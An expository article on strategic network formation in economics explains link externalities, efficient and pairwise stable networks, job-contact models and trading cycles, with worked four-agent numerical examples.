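# Strategic network formation: how payoffs that depend on the whole network create externalities between agents

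## Networks formed by choice: agents, links and payoffs

Strategic network formation is a branch of game theory and economics that treats networks as the result of choices. People, firms or countries form relationships with one another, keep those that leave them better off and drop the rest, and these decisions together produce the network. Economists in this field study which networks form this way and whether other networks would have served the participants better.

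News about jobs is a standard example. Many people hear of a vacancy from a friend, who may have heard of it from someone else. *An Overview of Social Networks and Economic Applications* (Jackson 2010) recounts a 1951 study in which Myers and Shultz interviewed textile workers in a New England mill town. They found that 62 percent had found their first job through a social contact, 23 percent had applied directly, and the remaining 15 percent had used agencies, advertisements or other means. A worker who wants to hear of vacancies thus has a reason to keep up friendships, though they take time. The value of a friendship depends on whom the friend knows, and therefore on friendships in which the worker has no part. The question is which network people will form if they all choose their friendships with this in mind.

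The same question comes up when firms enter research partnerships and when countries sign trade or defence agreements. It does not come up when a single actor plans the whole network, as an airline plans its routes, and Jackson (2003) leaves such cases aside in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*. A large body of work also studies random graphs, in which links form at random instead of through agents' choices.

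### Describing a network

An agent (many papers say "player") is a person, firm or country that can form links. A link is a direct relationship between two agents, and ij denotes the link between agents i and j. The network, g, is the set of links in place.

In a network of four agents, agent 1 is friends with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4, so g = {12, 23, 34}. The network is a line with 1 and 4 at its ends. An agent's degree is the number of links the agent has, which is 1 for the agents at the ends and 2 for those in the middle. A path is a chain of links that leads from one agent to another without passing through any agent twice, and the distance between two agents is the number of links on the shortest path. The only path between 1 and 4 goes through 2 and 3, so the distance between them is three.

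Much of the theory concerns what happens when a single link is added or removed. The network g + ij is g with the link ij added, and g − ij is g with that link removed. In the example, g + 14 joins the two ends of the line to form a circle, where every agent has degree 2 and is at most two links away from any other. A component is a maximal group of agents joined to one another by paths. Removing the middle link gives g − 23, which has two components, one with agents 1 and 2 and the other with 3 and 4. No path connects 1 and 4 in this network, so the distance between them is infinite by convention.

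Two other common shapes are the star and the complete network. In a star, one central agent has a link to every other agent, and there are no other links. A star of four agents has three links, as many as the line, but its largest distance is two. In the complete network, every pair has a link, so four agents have six links. Each of these can be present or absent, so four agents can form 2⁶ = 64 different networks. Ten agents can form more than 35 trillion, which is probably one reason economists rely so heavily on a few simple shapes. Lombardi, Ciardiello and Liu (2026) still write g + ij and g − ij in *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures*, and still use the empty network, the star and the complete network as benchmarks.

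In most of these models a link either exists or doesn't, but real relationships differ in strength, and the difference can matter. Granovetter interviewed people in Amherst, Massachusetts, about how they had found their jobs. Jackson reports that of the 54 who had heard of the job through a contact, 27.6 percent had been in touch with that contact less than once a year. In *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks*, Jackson (2001) nevertheless defends this simplification as a good first approximation to many economic and social relationships.

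### Payoffs that depend on the whole network

Agent i's payoff, u_i(g), is i's benefit minus i's cost when the network g is in place. In the lecture slides *Network Formation*, Sadler describes it as "utility for every possible network". So with four agents, agent 1's payoff function is a list of 64 numbers, one for each network the four could form.

Each agent's payoff depends on the entire network, including links between other agents. Nearly everything else in the subject follows from this assumption. *Building social networks under consent* (Gilles, 2019) illustrates it with five agents and the network {12, 13, 24, 34, 35}, in which agent 1 has a payoff of 1. When agents 4 and 5 form a link, agent 1's payoff rises to 5, even though agent 1 is still linked only to agents 2 and 3. The numbers are invented, but the definition of a payoff allows them.

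It helps to set this beside a simpler kind of payoff, in which each link has a value of its own and the agent just adds these up:

u_i(g) = sum of (b_ij − c_ij) over all j to whom i has a link

Here b_ij is the benefit to i of a link to j, and c_ij is the cost to i. The formula does not include links between other agents. If all payoffs had this form, each pair could decide on its own link without considering anyone else, and the four agents' network would be the result of six separate two-person decisions.

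Suppose a friend's news is worth 0.5 and a friendship costs each of the two friends 0.3. If only direct friends matter, agent 1 in the line {12, 23, 34} gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, whatever 3 and 4 do. Now suppose news travels further and loses half its value with every additional link, so that it is worth 0.25 from a distance of two and 0.125 from a distance of three. Agent 1 then gets 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 − 0.3 = 0.575. If 3 and 4 cut their link, agent 1's payoff drops to 0.45, although agent 1 had no say and still has the same single friend. Economists call such an effect on outsiders a link externality. *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) introduced this payoff rule in a more general form, in which the share of value that survives each further step can be any number between 0 and 1.

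Since u_i can be any function of g, a modeller can include many features of the network in it. Lombardi and colleagues, for instance, assume that each agent may drop out with some probability after everyone has paid for their links. The payoff is then an expected value that reflects the weakness of a star, in which the outer agents lose all contact with one another if the centre drops out.

### Efficient networks

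The usual measure of how good a network is for its agents is the sum of their payoffs. A network is efficient if no other network gives a larger sum; Jackson and Wolinsky call such a network "strongly efficient". With the numbers above (0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for news, 0.3 per friendship for each friend), the four shapes compare as follows.

| Network | Links | Payoffs of agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Sum |
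|---|---|---|---|
| Line {12, 23, 34} | 3 | 0.575, 0.65, 0.65, 0.575 | 2.45 |
| Circle {12, 23, 34, 14} | 4 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 2.60 |
| Star with agent 1 at the centre | 3 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 2.70 |
| Complete network | 6 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 2.40 |

At these values, no other network has a higher sum of payoffs than the star, so a star is efficient, whichever agent is at the centre. The complete network brings all agents as close together as possible, but its extra links cost more than the benefit they add.

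A second measure avoids adding up different agents' payoffs. A network is Pareto efficient if no other network would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The line is not Pareto efficient, because agents 1 and 4 get more in the circle and agents 2 and 3 get the same. The circle is Pareto efficient, even though its payoffs add up to less than the star's. Moving from the circle to the star would give three agents 0.05 more each, but the agent at the centre would lose 0.05, so the star does not rule the circle out. Every efficient network is Pareto efficient, but a Pareto efficient network need not be efficient.

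The right measure depends on whether agents can pay each other. If they can, the sum of payoffs is the natural measure, since the three agents who gain from the star could compensate the centre and still be better off. If payoffs stay with whoever receives them, as they may among friends, Jackson considers Pareto efficiency the more reasonable standard. He also points out that an efficient network is one that remains Pareto efficient however its total value is divided among the agents.

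### Who can form a link

Payoffs alone do not settle which network will form. It also matters whose agreement a link requires.

In two-sided link formation, both agents must consent to a link, but either can end it alone. Jackson and Wolinsky's model uses this rule, which suits friendships, contracts and alliances. In one-sided link formation, a single agent can create the link and bears its cost. *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (Bala and Goyal, 2000) bases its model on this rule. Citations are one-sided, since a researcher who cites a paper does not ask its author first. Sadler gives links between web pages and following someone on social media as further examples.

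In the line of four agents, adding the link 14 would shorten the distance between agents 1 and 4 from three to one, which is worth 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 to each of them. If the link costs each of them 0.3, both agree and the circle forms. If agent 1's cost were 0.4 instead, agent 1 would refuse, and under the two-sided rule the link would not form. Under a one-sided rule, agent 4 could pay 0.3 and create the link alone, and if news flows in both directions, agent 1 would gain 0.375 at no cost.

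In one-sided models, information need not flow both ways. In the version of Bala and Goyal's model that Sadler teaches, links have a direction, and an agent benefits only from agents it can reach by following links forwards. Arieli, Correia-da-Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks*, let both agents use a link that one of them pays for. An agent's cost is proportional to the number of links it sponsors, which can be smaller than its degree. Calculating payoffs therefore requires knowing who pays for each link as well as which links exist.

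Economists disagree about how much the one-sided models can explain. Gilles calls their social foundations unnatural and sees rather limited use for them in explaining social and economic life. Jackson says that most economic applications involve mutual consent, but that networks of one-directional links are also of interest. The criticism is strong for friendships and trade agreements but much weaker for citations or web links. One-sided formation also has a technical advantage, which Bala and Goyal mention. When only the agent who starts a link bears its cost, network formation is an ordinary noncooperative game in which each agent picks their own links. Models that require mutual consent need a notion of stability that allows two agents to act together.

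### Origins

Some of the earliest models with explicit costs and benefits of social ties dealt with job search. According to Jackson's encyclopedia entry *Network Formation*, Boorman used one in 1975 to study the trade-off between strong and weak ties. Network formation models also grew out of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of agents can achieve together and how they might divide the proceeds. Myerson (2003), in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games*, a paper first published in 1977, added a graph to such games to represent who could cooperate with whom. A group could produce something only if paths connected its members. The total did not depend on the arrangement of those paths, so the line, the circle, the star and the complete network of four agents would all have had the same value. Economists also got the word "link" from Myerson, while sociologists usually say "tie".

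In Myerson's paper, the graph was given. Aumann and Myerson (2003), in *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions*, first published in 1988, made the links the moves of a game. Their chapter opens with three agents, any two of whom can earn 60 together, while all three together can earn 72. If agents 1 and 2 meet first, they will link and take 30 each. Inviting agent 3 would put all three in the same bargaining position, with 24 each as the likely result, so they leave agent 3 out and 12 units of value go unearned. In Aumann and Myerson's game, pairs of agents get the chance to link in a fixed order. Both agents must agree to a link, and links are permanent. A pair that has declined may reconsider if another pair links afterwards. An agent can therefore credibly threaten to link with a third party if, and only if, the other agent does so first. The game proved hard to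 analyse even with three agents.

In 1996, Jackson and Wolinsky took the network itself as the starting point and let its value depend on "exactly how agents are interconnected". This dependence is hard to avoid when links are costly, because a complete network of four agents has three more links than a star, which add to its total cost. They compared the efficient networks with those that would survive if agents were free to form and cut links, and found cases in which no network was both efficient and stable.

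## What a link externality is

When agents i and j form a link, its externality on any other agent k is the change in k's payoff:

u_k(g + ij) − u_k(g)

The externality is positive if k gains and negative if k loses. Effects on i and j do not count, because they decide on the link. In the line {12, 23, 34} with the values used above, link 34 has an externality of 0.125 on agent 1.

One link can help some outsiders and harm others, and its effect can change as the rest of the network changes. Economists often describe a whole model as having positive or negative externalities, which requires a stricter condition. *Under-connected and over-connected networks* (Buechel and Hellmann, 2012) defines a model as having positive externalities if adding a link to any network never lowers an outsider's payoff, and negative externalities if it never raises one. Both definitions allow an effect of zero.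 *The Formation of Networks with Transfers among Players* (Bloch and Jackson, 2004) uses the more exact terms "nonnegative" and "nonpositive", and "no externalities" when outsiders' payoffs never change. Its examples include a market-sharing agreement between two firms, which has a positive externality because it leaves other firms with fewer competitors, and a free-trade agreement, which has a negative one because it harms the countries outside it.

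The conditions are strict, but the news-sharing payoffs of the four friends meet the condition for positive externalities. A new link can shorten the distance between other agents but never lengthen it, and outsiders bear none of its cost.

### The welfare effect of a single link

Let W(g) be the sum of all payoffs in the network g. The effect of the link ij on this sum is

W(g + ij) − W(g) = [u_i(g + ij) − u_i(g)] + [u_j(g + ij) − u_j(g)] + sum of [u_k(g + ij) − u_k(g)] over all other agents k

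Agents i and j each weigh only their own gain, so neither has a reason to consider the total effect on outsiders. This holds even if they care about other people, because u_i already includes any concern agent i has for a friend's happiness.

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 form a line, {12, 23}, and agent 4 has no links. A contact at distance d is again worth 0.5 to the power d, and each partner in a link pays c. If agents 3 and 4 link, agent 3 gains one contact at distance one, worth 0.5. Agent 4 gains three contacts, worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. Agent 2 gains 0.25 and agent 1 gains 0.125, and neither pays for the link. The changes in payoff at four values of c are as follows.

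| Cost c | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agents 3 and 4 together | Agents 1 and 2 together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.475 | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.950 |
| 0.6 | −0.100 | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.375 | 0.550 |
| 0.7 | −0.200 | 0.175 | −0.025 | 0.375 | 0.350 |
| 0.9 | −0.400 | −0.025 | −0.425 | 0.375 | −0.050 |

At a cost of 0.4, both agents want the link and it forms. At 0.9, neither wants it, and the group is better off without it. At 0.6 and 0.7, the link would benefit the group but does not form, for a different reason at each cost.

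At a link cost of 0.6, agent 3 refuses the link because it would cost agent 3 more than it brings. Agent 4 could change that by paying agent 3 any amount between 0.1 and 0.275, which would leave both better off without any contribution from agents 1 and 2. At a cost of 0.7, agent 3 would want at least 0.2, but agent 4 can offer no more than 0.175. Agents 1 and 2 would together gain 0.375 from the link, fifteen times the 0.025 shortfall, but they have no part in the decision. Agent 4 can no longer compensate agent 3 once the cost exceeds 0.6875, the point at which the two partners' joint gain falls to zero.

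The example takes the links 12 and 23 as given, although agent 2 would rather cut the link to agent 1, because it costs 0.6 and brings a benefit of only 0.5. The decomposition holds for any starting network, including one that would not last.

### Refusal by a partner

Buechel and Hellmann acknowledge that one could also regard agent 3's refusal as an external effect, because agent 3 ignores what agent 4 would gain. They prefer to reserve the term for effects on agents who are not involved in the link. This distinction is useful because the two problems can need different remedies. The two partners can overcome a refusal by bargaining with each other, whereas correcting an externality may require payments from agents who have no link to the one who must be persuaded.

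Bloch and Jackson give an example with three agents. The line {12, 23} gives agent 1 a payoff of 2, agent 2 nothing and agent 3 a loss of 1, and all other networks give everyone zero. Agent 3 will therefore accept the link to agent 2 only for a payment of at least 1, which agent 2 has no gain to fund. Agent 1 could send agent 2 the money, but if that payment depends only on the link 12, agent 2 does better to keep it and not link to agent 3.

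They also show that agents can fail to sustain the efficient network even when there are no externalities. In this second example, each agent's payoff depends only on its own number of links. Agent 1 gets 2 with one link and 1 with two. Agents 2 and 3 each lose 2 with one link and get zero with two. An agent without links gets zero. The complete network is efficient, with a total payoff of 1, but agent 1 gains by cutting either link, which leaves the former partner with a loss of 2. Agents 2 and 3 cannot pay agent 1 to keep its links, because they earn zero in the complete network and could also earn zero without any links.

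Under one-sided formation, an agent can create a link without the recipient's consent. That agent can therefore ignore any gain or loss to the recipient or to outsiders.

### Payoffs and incentives

An externality changes the level of an outsider's payoff. It may or may not change the outsider's own reasons for forming links. Economists describe this effect on incentives with the terms complements and substitutes. According to Hellmann (2009), in *Convexity and Complementarity in Network Formation*, links are strategic complements if an agent's gain from a given link never falls when other agents add links among themselves. They are strategic substitutes if it never rises. For agent k and a possible link kl, the comparison is between

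u_k(g + ij + kl) − u_k(g + ij) and u_k(g + kl) − u_k(g)

In the four-agent example, the link 34 raises agent 1's payoff by 0.125. It also makes a direct link to agent 4 less valuable to agent 1. Ignoring costs, a direct link would have added 0.5 to agent 1's payoff without the link 34, but it adds only 0.375 with it, because agent 1 already benefits from agent 4 through agents 2 and 3. If agent 4 had instead linked to a fifth agent, agent 1's payoff would have stayed the same, but the value of a link to agent 4 would have risen to 0.75. Hellmann presents the connections model, the payoff rule behind this example, as a natural case of substitutes, but whether links are substitutes evidently depends on which links the others add.

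A positive externality can also occur when links are complements. In a model by Goyal and Joshi that Hellmann uses, every agent produces some of a good that all agents enjoy, and linked agents share know-how that lowers their production costs. An agent with d links produces (d + 1)² units. If agents 1 and 2 form the first link, each raises output from 1 to 4, so every outsider gains 6. The link also raises agent 3's gain from a link to agent 1 from 4.5 to 6.5, before subtracting the cost of the link, because shared know-how raises agent 1's output more when agent 1 already has a link.

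An externality can lower an agent's payoff without changing its incentives to form links. Suppose every link between two other agents lowers an agent's payoff by 1, whatever else is in the network. The value of the agent's own links then doesn't depend on which links the others form.

The literature's vocabulary is misleading here. Hellmann, in *Pairwise Stable Networks in Homogeneous Societies with Weak Link Externalities*, uses "link externalities" for effects on incentives. Similarly, *Network Data* (2019) calls a model "externality free" if the value two agents create by linking does not depend on links elsewhere. The example of the outsider who loses 1 per link would be externality free in that sense, even though every link in it does harm.

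Incentives determine which links agents add or cut, and Hellmann (2013), in *On the existence and uniqueness of pairwise stable networks*, uses them to establish when a network exists that nobody wants to change. Whether such a network is good for the group depends on payoff levels.

Confusing them can do harm in practice, as a case from the US Air Force Academy suggests. Carrell and colleagues, whose work Sadler and Golub (2021) discuss in *Games on Endogenous Networks*, estimated from randomly assigned groups that weaker first-year cadets would benefit from having more strong students around them. They then designed groups on that basis, and the weaker cadets did worse. Friendships between weak and strong cadets were much less likely to form in the designed groups than in the random ones. Sadler and Golub explain this with a model in which students who study together help each other, but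 time spent studying makes friendships harder to keep up. The benefits passed between friends instead of reaching outsiders, but the designers had still relied on friendships that the students had too little reason to form.

### How far an externality reaches

In the four-agent example, the link 34 benefits agents 1 and 2 only because agent 3 is connected to them. Without the link 23, agents 1 and 2 would form a separate component, and nothing agents 3 and 4 did would affect them.

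Jackson calls a model component additive if the total value of a network is the sum of the values of its components, each valued on its own. For example, the value of {12, 34} is the value of {12} plus the value of {34}. This rules out externalities between components but allows them within a component. The condition concerns only total value, so a modeller who wants each component's value to stay with its members has to assume that separately. Jackson considers component additivity natural for social relationships but not for an oligopoly, where a few large firms compete and an alliance that lowers two firms' costs can hurt a rival with no alliances. Component additivity also fails for Goyal and Joshi's public good, because agents with no links benefit from what the others produce.

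The difference matters because an agent can escape a harm that travels along links by cutting them. Joshi and Mahmud (2014), in *Network Formation under Multiple Sources of Externalities*, study this in a model where agents first form links and then choose an action, such as how much to produce. They assume that direct links are beneficial and compare two ways harm might spread. If it spreads through indirect links, agents may sort themselves into closed groups, where everyone links to everyone else in the group and nobody links to another group, because that would expose them to the new partner's contacts. If the harm reaches all agents regardless of links, for instance through a market price, closing a group offers no protection, and they find that networks in which everyone has the same number of links can form.

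Link externalities also differ from "network effects" in the adoption of products. A link externality comes from the creation of the relationship itself, even if nobody changes their behaviour afterwards. A messaging app becomes more useful to its users as their friends install it, but the friendships already exist, and each person chooses only whether to install the app. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal, Jackson and colleagues, 2006) analyses decisions of this general type, in which a player's well-being depends on the player's own action and the actions of neighbours in a given network.

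### Competition for job news

So far, news has been something that friends can share without using it up, but only one person can fill a job vacancy. *Job contact networks* (Calvó-Armengol, 2004) bases its model of network formation on this rivalry.

All agents start out employed. Each loses the job with probability b and hears of a vacancy with probability a. Unemployed agents take any job they hear of. Employed agents pass the news to one of their unemployed contacts, chosen at random. If a contact has d links, the probability that this contact does not provide a job is

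q(d) = 1 − a(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − b)^d] / (bd)

Here a(1 − b) is the probability that the contact has a vacancy to pass on, and the fraction is the chance that the agent receives it. An agent's probability of finding a job through contacts is 1 minus the product of q(d) over all the agent's contacts. This probability rises with each additional contact and falls when an existing contact gains more links. Agents more than two links away have no effect on it.

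When a and b are both 0.5, a contact with no other links provides a job with probability 0.25, and a contact with two links in total does so with probability 0.1875. If agents 3 and 4 add a link to the line {12, 23}, the probabilities of finding a job through contacts change as follows.

| Agent | Before the link 34 | After the link 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 39.1% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 39.1% |
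| 4 | 0% | 18.8% |

Agent 2 loses because agent 3 may now pass a vacancy to agent 4 instead. When friends shared news freely, agent 2 gained 0.25 from the same link in the same network.

An agent needs help from contacts only after losing a job and not hearing of another, which happens with probability 0.25. If a job is worth 1, the link therefore raises agent 3's payoff by about 0.051 and agent 4's by about 0.047 before costs, and lowers agent 2's by 0.012. If the link costs agents 3 and 4 0.045 each, both still gain slightly, so they form it, and the sum of payoffs falls by 0.004.

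With agent 4 as a competitor, agent 2's link to agent 3 is worth only 0.035, less than its cost, so agent 2 would cut it. That leaves two separate pairs, whose total payoff is higher than the original line's. A harmful link can therefore set off changes that more than make up for the harm, and decomposing a single step does not show this.

Calvó-Armengol sums up the model by saying that direct contacts are beneficial and contacts two links away are detrimental. Under the definition above, the model has no positive externalities, because the benefit of a new link goes to the two partners, who take it into account, and the effect on everyone else is zero or negative. Externalities of both signs appear in an extension of the model, where an employed agent with no unemployed contacts can pass news to an employed one, who may pass it on once more. A contact two links away is then both a competitor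 and a source of news, and the net effect depends on the rest of the network. Moehlmeier, Rusinowska and Tanimura (2016), in *A Degree-Distance-Based Connections Model with Negative and Positive Externalities*, also get both signs by making indirect contacts valuable, but less so the more links those contacts have.

The harm to outsiders adds up when everyone acquires more contacts. If all agents have the same number of links, and a and b are again 0.5, each agent's chance of finding a job through contacts is 25 percent with one link and 38 percent with three. The chance peaks at just over 40 percent with seven links and then declines. Beyond seven, unemployment rises if everyone adds links, even though each agent would still benefit from adding one alone.

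Besides externalities, Calvó-Armengol identifies other causes of inefficiency, including refusal by a partner with less to gain. The arrangement of the links also matters, even when their number is right. Moving one link turns a circle of four agents into a triangle with the fourth agent attached to one corner, and both networks have four links. At the same values of a and b, the average chance of getting a job through contacts is 34.0 percent in the circle and 31.6 percent in the other network.

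### Externalities without inefficiency

An externality leads two agents to the wrong decision only if counting the effect on outsiders would reverse it. In the job example, this happens only when link 34 costs each partner between about 0.043 and 0.047, where the link forms but lowers total welfare. Below that range, the link forms and raises total welfare despite the harm to agent 2. Above it, agent 4 does not want the link, and the group is better off without it.

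Whole networks can turn out well for the same reason. Buechel and Hellmann cite Jackson and Wolinsky's result that, in the news-sharing model, the complete network is efficient when the cost of a link is low enough, and is also the only network agents will not want to change. With the values used here, this holds for any cost below 0.25. Adding a missing link raises the value of news from the other agent from at most 0.25 to 0.5, so at a cost of 0.2 every unlinked pair wants to link. Four agents then get a total payoff of 3.6, compared with 3.3 in a star. Some of the links benefit outsiders as they form, but the partners want them anyway.

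*When Do Markets Work?* (2026) studies a related problem in markets, where each consumer's consumption helps or harms others through several fixed networks. It derives a condition under which the market outcome remains Pareto efficient despite these externalities. Regular networks, in which every agent has the same number of links, satisfy this condition.

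## When a network is stable

A link can harm or benefit outsiders only if it forms and lasts, so the theory needs a test of which networks last. The standard test in game theory is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only their own choice. But this test rules out very little when a link needs the consent of both agents.

### The announcement game

Myerson proposed a simple game of link formation in 1991. Every agent lists the agents they want to link to, without seeing anyone else's list, and a link forms between each pair who name each other. Jackson points out that the game always has an equilibrium in which nobody names anybody. If all the other lists are empty, an agent gets no links whatever names they write down, so they gain nothing by changing their list. This is true whatever the payoffs, even if every link would benefit everyone.

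In the earlier example of four friends who share news, each friendship costs each of the two people in it 0.3. An agent can drop links by shortening their own list, but cannot add a link to somebody who has not named them. A network is therefore an equilibrium outcome whenever no agent would gain by dropping links, even if two unlinked agents would like to be friends. Of the 64 possible networks, 41 meet this condition, including the empty network, the line and every network with a single link.

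The empty network can be an equilibrium even when two agents would both gain from a link, because they cannot coordinate changes to their lists. The star and the circle are also equilibria of this game, with the same selfish agents. Gilles's reading of the empty equilibrium as a sign that purely selfish agents would fail to build networks therefore seems too strong. Gilles turns to models of trust to explain why people build them anyway.

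One remedy is to assume that agents occasionally make mistakes. If agent 2 might write agent 1's name by mistake, agent 1 has a reason to write agent 2's, because doing so could produce a welcome link and otherwise does no harm. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç (2008), in *Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation*, use a version of this idea called proper equilibrium, in which mistakes that lower an agent's payoff more are less likely. They show that every mutually beneficial link forms in such an equilibrium, provided that agents in equilibrium networks are never indifferent to a change in their own links. Another remedy is to fix the order of moves, as in Aumann and Myerson's game, but Jackson warns that the outcome can then depend on details such as who proposes first.

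### Pairwise stability

Jackson and Wolinsky defined a stable network directly, without specifying a game. A network g is pairwise stable if it meets two conditions:

1. For every link ij in g, u_i(g) ≥ u_i(g − ij) and u_j(g) ≥ u_j(g − ij).
2. For every pair i and j without a link in g, if u_i(g + ij) > u_i(g), then u_j(g + ij) < u_j(g).

Under condition 1, no agent gains by cutting one of its links, which it can do without its partner's consent. Under condition 2, if one agent would gain from adding a missing link, the other would lose from it and so refuses. If one would gain and the other is indifferent, the link forms, so a network without it is not stable.

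The circle {12, 23, 34, 14} gives each of the four friends 0.65. Checking it takes two steps.

- **Cutting a link.** If agent 1 cuts the link to agent 4, the circle becomes a line with 1 and 4 at its ends. Agent 1 saves 0.3, but agent 4's news now arrives through 3 and 2 and is worth 0.125 instead of 0.5. Agent 1's payoff falls to 0.575. All positions in a circle are alike, so no agent wants to cut any link.
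- **Adding a link.** The missing links are 13 and 24. If agents 1 and 3 link, each other's news rises in value from 0.25 to 0.5, but each pays 0.3, and their payoffs fall to 0.60. The same goes for agents 2 and 4, so neither link forms.

The circle is therefore pairwise stable. The line is not, because agents 1 and 4 would each gain 0.075 by linking. The complete network is not stable either, because any agent would gain 0.05 by cutting a link. The star is stable because the centre would lose 0.2 by cutting a link, an outer agent would lose its whole payoff of 0.7 by cutting its link, and two outer agents would each lose 0.05 by linking. Only seven of the 64 possible networks are pairwise stable: the four stars, one for each possible centre, and the three circles. Since the circle has a lower total payoff than the star, a stable network need not be efficient.

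Pairwise stability requires little of agents. Each must know how adding or cutting one link would change their own payoff, and two agents must be able to agree to form a link between them.

### Cutting several links, coalitions and payments

In a pairwise Nash network, agents must also be unable to gain by cutting several links at once. Gilles gives an example with three agents in which the complete network gives each agent a payoff of 3. If agent 3 cuts one link, its payoff drops to 0. If it cuts both, only the link between agents 1 and 2 remains, and agent 3 gets 5. The complete network is pairwise stable but not pairwise Nash, because agent 3 does best by cutting both its links and benefiting from the one between the others. Pairwise Nash stability assumes that agents can compare many more alternatives. An agent with ten links has ten ways to cut one of them but 1,023 ways to cut one or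 more.

In many models this makes no difference. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç prove that the same networks satisfy both concepts exactly when payoffs meet a condition on the joint value of an agent's links. In a pairwise stable network, the condition means that no group of an agent's links has negative joint value. It holds in the news-sharing model and in Jackson and Wolinsky's model of researchers who divide their time among joint projects. The circle shows why it holds for news. Cutting one link lowers agent 1's payoff by only 0.075, because news still arrives from the other direction, but cutting both lowers it by 0.65.

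A network is strongly stable if no group of agents can make some of its members better off and none worse off by adding links among themselves and cutting links that involve at least one of them. Gilles illustrates how this differs from pairwise stability with three traders, each of whom starts with one of two goods, with equal probability, and wants both. The members of a connected group share the costs of its links equally. If a link costs 0.51, two traders who link up get −0.005 each, because half the time they hold the same good. Three traders joined by two links get about 0.014 each. The empty network is therefore pairwise stable, since any pair would lose by linking, but it isn't strongly stable, since all three traders would gain by forming two links at once.

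For the four friends, strong stability rules out no further networks. An agent with d links can get at most 0.75 − 0.05d, so an agent in a circle can improve on 0.65 only by having a single link, to a partner who is linked to everyone. That partner would have to accept a third link and would drop from 0.65 to 0.60, so the circle is strongly stable. A similar argument shows that the star is too.

Jackson and van den Nouweland show in *Strongly stable networks* that if the members of each component share its value equally, the strongly stable networks, where they exist, are the efficient ones. The circle is strongly stable but inefficient because agents here keep the payoffs they earn. With equal shares, everyone would get 0.675 in a star, and all four would agree to leave the circle for it. Strong stability is demanding because agents must know the network's structure and be able to act together.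 Jackson considers it more suitable for agreements among a few large firms than for friendships in a large society.

Stability with transfers allows payments between the two partners in a link. Two agents then add a link if it raises their joint payoff, even if one of them would lose without a payment. In the usual version, they also keep a link as long as it doesn't lower their joint payoff. A pairwise stable network can therefore fail this test if a payment would lead two agents to add a link, and a network that isn't pairwise stable can pass if a payment preserves a link that one partner would have cut. The test assumes that the partners know what the link is worth to each of them and can hold each other to the payment.

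### The trading cycle

Sometimes no network is pairwise stable. Jackson and Watts (2002), in *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks*, define an improving path as a sequence of networks in which each step adds or removes a single link. An agent who cuts a link must gain from it, and when two agents add a link, at least one must gain and neither may lose. A network is pairwise stable exactly when no improving path leads away from it. Since the number of networks is finite, agents who keep following improving paths without reaching a stable network must eventually return to one they have left.

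In their example, agents trade goods with everyone they can reach through links. An agent gains more from trade when connected to more traders, though each additional trader adds less than the one before. The two partners bear the cost of a link, but the improved flow of goods can also benefit others. Jackson gives these payoffs for four traders.

| Network | Payoffs of agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Next change | Who gains |
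|---|---|---|---|
| {12, 34} | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2 and 3 form a link | Agents 2 and 3, from 7 to 8 each |
| {12, 23, 34} | 13, 8, 8, 13 | 3 cuts the link to 4 | Agent 3, from 8 to 11 |
| {12, 23} | 11, 6, 11, 0 | 2 cuts the link to 3 | Agent 2, from 6 to 7 |
| {12} | 7, 7, 0, 0 | 3 and 4 form a link | Agents 3 and 4, from 0 to 7 each |

The last change restores {12, 34}, and the sequence starts again. A cycle alone does not prove that no network is stable, because agents might settle on a network outside it. In this trading model, however, no pairwise stable network exists.

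External effects drive the cycle. The link 23 raises total payoffs by 14, but 12 of that goes to agents 1 and 4, who take no part in the decision. Agent 3 then pays for two links and cuts the one to agent 4, which costs it more than it brings. Agent 3 gains 3 from the cut, while the others lose 17 in total. Agent 4 loses 13, and agents 1 and 2 lose 2 each although they keep all their links.

Losing the link 34 harms agent 2 and also gives agent 2 a reason to cut the link 23, which is worth 1 to agent 2 while the link 34 exists and −1 once it has gone. After agent 2 cuts the link 23, agent 3 wants to link to agent 4, because that link would raise agent 3's payoff by 7, whereas it would have lowered it by 3 while agent 3 was linked to agent 2.

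Payments could stop the cycle at the line {12, 23, 34}. Agents 3 and 4 together get 21 there but only 11 without their link, so agent 4 could pay agent 3 more than 3 to keep it and still be much better off. By symmetry, agent 1 could pay agent 2 to keep the link 12. The link 23 needs no payment, and a fourth link would connect nobody new.

### Foresight

Agents in the cycle look only one step ahead. Agent 3 cuts its link to agent 4 to raise its payoff from 8 to 11, but agent 2 responds by cutting its link to agent 3, who then gets nothing until agent 4 links up again. If all four networks last equally long, agent 3 averages 6.5 over the cycle, which is less than the 8 it gave up, so an agent who foresaw the cycle would have kept the link.

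Farsighted stability assumes that agents reason this way. They compare their present payoff with the one they expect after others react, so they may accept a temporary loss or turn down a link that looks attractive now. One version applies to a set of networks rather than to a single one. It requires that agents have no reason to leave the set, because the reactions could leave them no better off than before, and that farsighted changes lead from every network outside the set to one inside it. The set must also be as small as these two requirements allow. Such a set always exists, even where no single network is pairwise stable, but it may contain many networks, in which case it predicts little.

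Foresight requires more knowledge than any of the other concepts, because agents must know one another's payoffs and work out long chains of responses. Jackson considers this reasonable for small networks whose members know each other well. He finds short-sighted models quite reasonable for large networks, where people can hardly predict such reactions. Laboratory experiments could test whether people look ahead even in small networks.

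### When cycles cannot occur

Jackson and Watts (2001), in *The Existence of Pairwise Stable Networks*, give a condition that rules out cycles. Suppose a function w assigns a number to every network, and a change to one link is an improving step exactly when it raises w. Every step along an improving path then raises w, so the path can never return to an earlier network. Since the number of networks is finite, the path must end, and it ends at a pairwise stable network. If agents are never indifferent between two networks that differ by one link, such a function must also exist whenever there are no cycles. The trading example cannot have one, because w would have to rise four times and end at its starting value.

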